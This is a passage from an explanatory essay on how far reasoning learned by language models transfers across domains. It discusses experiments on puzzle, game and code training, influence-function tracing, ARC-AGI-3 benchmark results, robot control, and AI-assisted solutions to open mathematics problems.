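The same problem affects some of the largest reported transfers. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, built a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained each copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problem and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks, which require step-by-step procedures, raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points.

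Stojanovski and colleagues consider this strong evidence of transferable reasoning. But their reward included a bonus for correct formatting, and rewards jumped early in training as the models learned to earn it. The final tests counted only correct answers, but better formatting could still have raised scores, because a program has to find an answer before it can mark it correct. In a separate experiment, a model trained on several games improved only from 0% to 3.3% on one it had not practised. If skills learned from games barely carried over to another game, they are unlikely to explain a 21.8-point gain in algebra.

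Better formatting can't raise every score. Models trained on algebra or games got slightly worse at ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles presented as text. The gains also depend on the starting model. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematics problems, a Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark, while a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1, even though the Llama model trained for more steps.

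Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested transfer in every direction among four subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time, with these changes in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
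| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic problems concern knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on them improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But no other subject improved logic or puzzles nearly as much as training on those problems did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring it out, while it had seen few problems like the logic and puzzle ones. If so, the gains in mathematics mostly reflect selection of existing abilities, and the small gains in logic and puzzles from training on other subjects are better evidence of how well reasoning transfers.

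The science scores are harder to interpret. The model initially scored about 10% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing, so the whole gain could come from giving answers in the correct format more often.

The order of subjects also mattered. In a separate evaluation, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics lowered this to 25.4%, but a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8%.

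### From puzzles and games to mathematics

A gain in hard mathematics from training on other subjects is better evidence, especially if the model can already answer questions. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions and trained it only on puzzles whose solutions must satisfy several constraints. The share of hard olympiad problems it could solve, given many attempts at each, rose from 16% to 36%.

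The researchers divided the model's reasoning into nine kinds of step and tracked how it combined them. Imitating puzzle solutions taught the model new patterns of steps and raised its score by 7 points. Reinforcement learning tended to suppress some of this variety, so the researchers added a bonus for correct solutions that differed from the model's usual ones. The model had learned mathematics in earlier training, and the puzzles added no mathematics problems, so the gain probably came from better use of what it already knew. But the model learned some of the useful patterns from the solutions it imitated rather than discovering them itself.

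*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports transfer between more closely related tasks, from finding counterexamples to ordinary mathematics tests. The transfer appeared after reinforcement learning but not after imitation alone.

Social games seem to help less. In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models play characters in murder mysteries, where the murderer tries to avoid detection and the others question each other before voting. They then trained models to favour winning players' actions over losing players' actions. Scores in mathematics and instruction-following typically rose by 2.5 to 3.3 points, with smaller gains on tests of factual knowledge. More complicated mysteries produced larger gains in mathematics. This is what one would expect if the games taught some procedure, such as keeping track of several constraints, though Cai and colleagues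 did not isolate one.

### What code adds to pretraining

Many researchers believe that code in pretraining data improves reasoning in general, but the results are mixed. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual reasons for expecting transfer, which are plausible: code is logically consistent, combines simple parts into larger ones, and is less ambiguous than ordinary language.

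*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares models trained on the same number of tokens, with and without code. The model trained with code was much better at programming, but it scored about 14% lower on harder mathematics tests and 2% lower on two tests of everyday reasoning. The difference was small on easier school mathematics. Because the number of tokens was fixed, the code replaced other data. Code may therefore improve reasoning but still lower the scores if the data it replaced would have helped more.

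*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports the effect of making code 25%, 35% or 45% of the training data. In models with a billion parameters, a larger share of code correlated strongly with lower scores on tests of physical common sense and more weakly with higher scores on some tests of social reasoning. Three proportions are too few for a reliable correlation, and the paper warns that results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

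### Which documents a model draws on

Another approach is to trace a model's answers back to its training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much more likely an answer would become if training gave one document slightly more weight:

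influence = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*.

Here *f* is the log-probability of the answer, *L* is the training error on the document, and the gradients ∇*f* and ∇*L* describe how each changes with the model's weights. The matrix *H* describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. Calculating *H* exactly is impossible for models this large, so the researchers approximated it.

They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the mathematics questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Answers to many of the arithmetic steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had less influence.

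The influential documents often explained a procedure instead. When the larger model calculated the slope of a line, at least one of the 100 most influential documents always showed how to do it, in code or in a formula. Code was also more common among the most influential documents than in the training data overall, though this was true both of documents that made answers more likely and of those that made them less likely.

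This is good evidence that the models had learned procedures and were not just looking up answers. But a document that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions, not with arithmetic. The procedures worked with different numbers but only within one kind of problem, and people had written them down. Ruis and colleagues also searched only a small sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rarer documents that mattered more.

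### Learning to run a program from its source code

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested directly whether a model can learn a usable procedure from code. They trained models on programs with examples of their inputs and outputs, then on the source code of other programs without examples, and asked what those other programs would output. The models could often work out the answer, especially when they wrote out the steps. They did much worse when the training data described the same programs in ordinary language. The form of code therefore seems to help, although this may be because the models had already been trained on code.

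The ability carried over to a different kind of program. The researchers taught OpenAI's GPT-4o to work through common programming exercises, then trained it on the source code of three ciphers they had invented. One cipher shifts each letter by a fixed amount plus the letter's position in the text. GPT-4o could not use these ciphers beforehand, but after training on the code alone it encrypted new text with reasonable accuracy. Its accuracy was more even across shifts than after training on worked examples, which gave higher accuracy for the shifts that were common in those examples.

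Reinforcement learning helped models use programs that they had seen before they learned how code relates to its results. Cook and colleagues trained models on the source code of arithmetic programs, then had them practise running some of those programs, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation. On the remaining programs, a model with 1 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning did better than one with 8 billion trained by imitation. This suggests that practice in one field could help in another by teaching a model to carry out procedures that it has only read about. The researchers tested this only in fine-tuning, with one run of each experiment, and don't know how far the same thing happens in pretraining.

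## How the strongest models do on unfamiliar problems

Outside researchers test the strongest models of 2026 by giving the finished models unfamiliar kinds of problems and seeing how well they do. They can't run controlled training experiments on these models because the developers keep the training data private.

A high score may mean little if the developers have already trained the model on something similar. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence for this reason, since enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce almost any level of skill at a single task. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly, and averaged over many tasks, it is

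generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

*Priors* are the relevant information a learner starts with, and *experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* measures how much of the solution goes beyond what that experience shows. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a game, but one takes 50 moves to master it and the other takes 5,000. The first is more intelligent by this measure.

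### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, an organisation that Chollet co-founded, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026 to test this kind of efficiency. ARC Prize describes the benchmark's turn-based games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. Unlike the General Problem Solver, a player has to formulate the problem as well as solve it.

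ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

When the benchmark launched in March, frontier models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in the same setups, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz also reported that month that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup.

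### What the gap between setups means

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both, with different settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
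| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra's weights were the same in both setups, so differences in training can't explain the gap. The model could evidently work out the rules of almost every game, but it often failed when it had to decide what to write down. Deciding what to write down is itself a useful general skill, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should succeed without help. But people remember what they have just tried, so the adapted setup is closer to the human test in this respect.

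Discarded reasoning may also explain some of the low early scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in an official setup that deleted its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize defended using the same official setup for every company as the fair way to compare them.

### Methods, practice or search

A near-perfect score has at least three possible explanations, and all of them may be partly true. The model may have learned general methods during training, its developers may have trained it for this kind of test, or it may search through many possibilities while it plays.

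In the adapted setup at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It would have needed more actions than people if it had relied on trying moves until something worked. ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from machines. Astra could still have searched by simulating moves in its reasoning, but only after working out the rules. The table also doesn't show that Astra needed little computation. The adapted run cost $17,000 at maximum effort and about $23,000 with no reasoning effort.

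ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run code. For the maze game, it wrote one program to find routes, others for combat and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Programmers routinely split problems into parts and check their work like this, so the model probably learned these habits from their code, but it applied them to an unfamiliar game. The winner of a milestone prize in ARC Prize (2026) also used a small open model that treated each game as a coding problem. So a model can get far in these games if it can turn them into a kind of problem it has practised.

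Training for the test is harder to rule out than memorising its answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports leading scores on hidden tasks to limit overfitting and leaks. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train on thousands of similar games. They also have a motive to do so, since OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the ARC-AGI-3 score.

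The best way to tell whether a model has general methods or has only practised similar problems is to test it on a new format before anyone can train for it. The closest ARC-AGI-3 came to this was its launch in March, when the models failed almost completely. Testing current models on a different kind of game, with their reasoning preserved between moves, would be much more informative. A model should keep most of its score if it has general methods, and lose most of it if it has only practised games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

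### Steering a robot

Controlling a robot is a much larger change of format for a language model. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

How impressive this is depends on how much of the movement the model controls. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced models, found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a separate controller that handled the movement, or used simple orientation tools. None of the models the team tested could control a humanoid without such a controller. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that slow reasoning and internet connections cause long delays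 between commands, which matter more for a real robot than for a simulation that can be paused.

These results suggest that a model can carry over its ability to plan a task but not the skill of moving a body. General methods have not made up for that missing skill, although newer models are improving.

### The wave of solved problems

Models could not have memorised the answers to open problems in mathematics, because nobody had found them. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked problems by how often papers mention them and found that researchers and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

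The early suspicion that models were mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might need luck more than insight, now looks doubtful. The mathematician Timothy Gowers observed in August that almost all the most famous AI results so far were examples or counterexamples, but in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) he doubted that models have a special affinity for them. Later counts support his doubt. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 78 counterexamples, or 21%, among the 372 problems on which OpenAI published results in October.

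However, the type of result is weak evidence of how a model reached it, because a counterexample may require a deep idea and a proof may only combine standard arguments.

### An idea from number theory

The *unit distance problem* is a good case to examine because nine mathematicians have described the solution in detail. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős found that a square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and conjectured in 1946 that, for any fixed *ε* > 0, no arrangement could keep reaching *n*^(1+*ε*) pairs as *n* grows. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026.

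Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. In outline:

1. Treat each point of Erdős's grid as a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Some fractions in this number system have length 1, such as 3/5 + (4/5)*i*. Two points that differ by one of them are one unit apart.
2. Move to a larger number system, in which each number has *f* complex coordinates, and find at least *u*^*f* numbers whose coordinates all have length 1.
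3. Take all the numbers in a bounded region, with a fixed limit on their denominators, and keep one coordinate of each. This gives a set of points in the plane.

The average point then has at least

(π*u* / 36*v*)^*f*

others at distance 1, where *v* measures how thinly the numbers are spread. If *u* is more than about 11.5 times *v*, this average grows exponentially with *f*. The total number of points grows at most exponentially too, so the average is at least a fixed power of it, which is what the conjecture ruled out. In the simplified proof the exponent is only about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed gain is enough.

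Larger number systems usually spread their numbers more thinly, which would cancel the gain. The model solved this problem with *infinite class field towers*, a tool from algebraic number theory. These are endless sequences of larger and larger number systems in which *v* stays bounded.

So the model imported a method from another field. Mathematicians had already used these towers to design codes and pack spheres, and some had considered other number systems for Erdős's problem. The unusual step was to keep enlarging the number system. Will Sawin, one of the nine, says people might have missed this step because the natural generalisation to any one fixed system gives essentially the same count as the original grid, so there was no reason to expect a sequence of systems to do better.

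The nine draw different lessons from the proof. Thomas Bloom attributes the model's success to extraordinary patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Arul Shankar considers the idea original and ingenious, and notes that the model went through many approaches quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group of experts would have found the construction if somebody had asked them to look for a counterexample. These views are compatible, since a model trained on many fields can combine tools that few people know all of, but it still has to identify which combination is worth pursuing.

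Other results show similar reuse. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says OpenAI's model used one of his own tricks, based on the theory of dynamical systems, in two of the October solutions. He says the two problems could hardly be further apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers also adapted the main technique from the AI's unit distance result to disprove another major conjecture a week later.

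### How much of it is search

Gowers, in his contribution to the unit distance paper, proposes a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose an expert could reconstruct it in time *t* with a hint of *k* bits. The difficulty is then roughly

2^*k* + *t*,

because an expert without the hint could try all 2^*k* possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, though it was worth more here because most experts believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the whole hint for this proof would be fairly short.

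The formula shows how search can look like insight: a model that can make a thousand times as many attempts as a person needs about ten fewer bits of hint, even if it judges ideas no better. But finding a proof that needs a 50-bit hint would take about 10^15 attempts without it, so a model that found the proof would need good judgement about which directions to abandon. In August, Gowers thought models still lacked the human "nose" for this and often pursued reductions that led nowhere, though he expected them to improve quickly.

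The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is some evidence that the strongest models have discovered general-purpose problem-solving methods. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on the proof with Claude, as saying that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him with ideas that astonished him. The argument builds on one that Stepanov devised for a related problem. Because a person narrowed the search at the start, the proof isn't a clean test of the model's judgement.

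OpenAI's October results involved much less human guidance. The model worked mostly from a single prompt, and Leech and colleagues report an average of about three hours of ordinary computing per result. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, so if the failures took as long as the successes, it used about 32 hours of computing for each problem with a result. That is a modest search compared with the 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. It is also far too little to find long proofs by blind search, so most of the guidance must have come from the model's weights.

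The problems the model failed to solve would be just as informative, but OpenAI has not identified them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). If the failures clustered in a few fields, that would suggest the model relies on field-specific skills. If they occurred in every field but mostly on problems that need long hints, the model would more likely be limited by its ability to search for solutions.

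Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, using 68 open problems that Bloom had chosen for interest and difficulty. Each model worked alone with a budget of $300 per problem and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. The lower success rate doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because the problems, models and proof requirements were different. Repeating the test at $30 and $3,000 per problem would show how much success depends on the amount of search.

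### General-purpose or trained for mathematics

Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes OpenAI as saying that a general-purpose reasoning model produced the unit distance proof, not a system trained specifically for mathematics. Accounts of the later model differ. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, attributes the October results to one internal frontier model, presumably the one that solved Navier–Stokes, while TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* calls the Navier–Stokes model specialised.

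Calling a model general-purpose doesn't show that its mathematical methods came from other kinds of training, because it may have trained on an enormous amount of mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, a single released model, provides stronger evidence. It scored about 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and also did well on ARC-AGI-3, so the same weights can handle both research-level mathematics and games that come without instructions. But a model that had practised each separately would also be able to do both. To find out whether training on one caused the ability at the other, researchers would need controlled experiments like those they run on small models.

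### Compared with people

In November 2025, Sutskever said that models generalise far worse than people. GPT-6 Astra now needs fewer actions than a typical person in ARC-AGI-3 games. But those counts begin at the first move, and Sutskever was also complaining about how much training a model needs beforehand. That training belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula, and no one has measured it for models or people. A model that reads trillions of tokens and then learns a game in 50 moves may still be a less efficient learner than a person who takes 100.

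Commentators disagree about how far the new abilities extend. ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raised the possibility in November 2026 that models could solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test. Games, robot tasks and Lean proofs all have such a test, so success on them cannot show how well the same models would do on tasks without one, such as planning a wedding.
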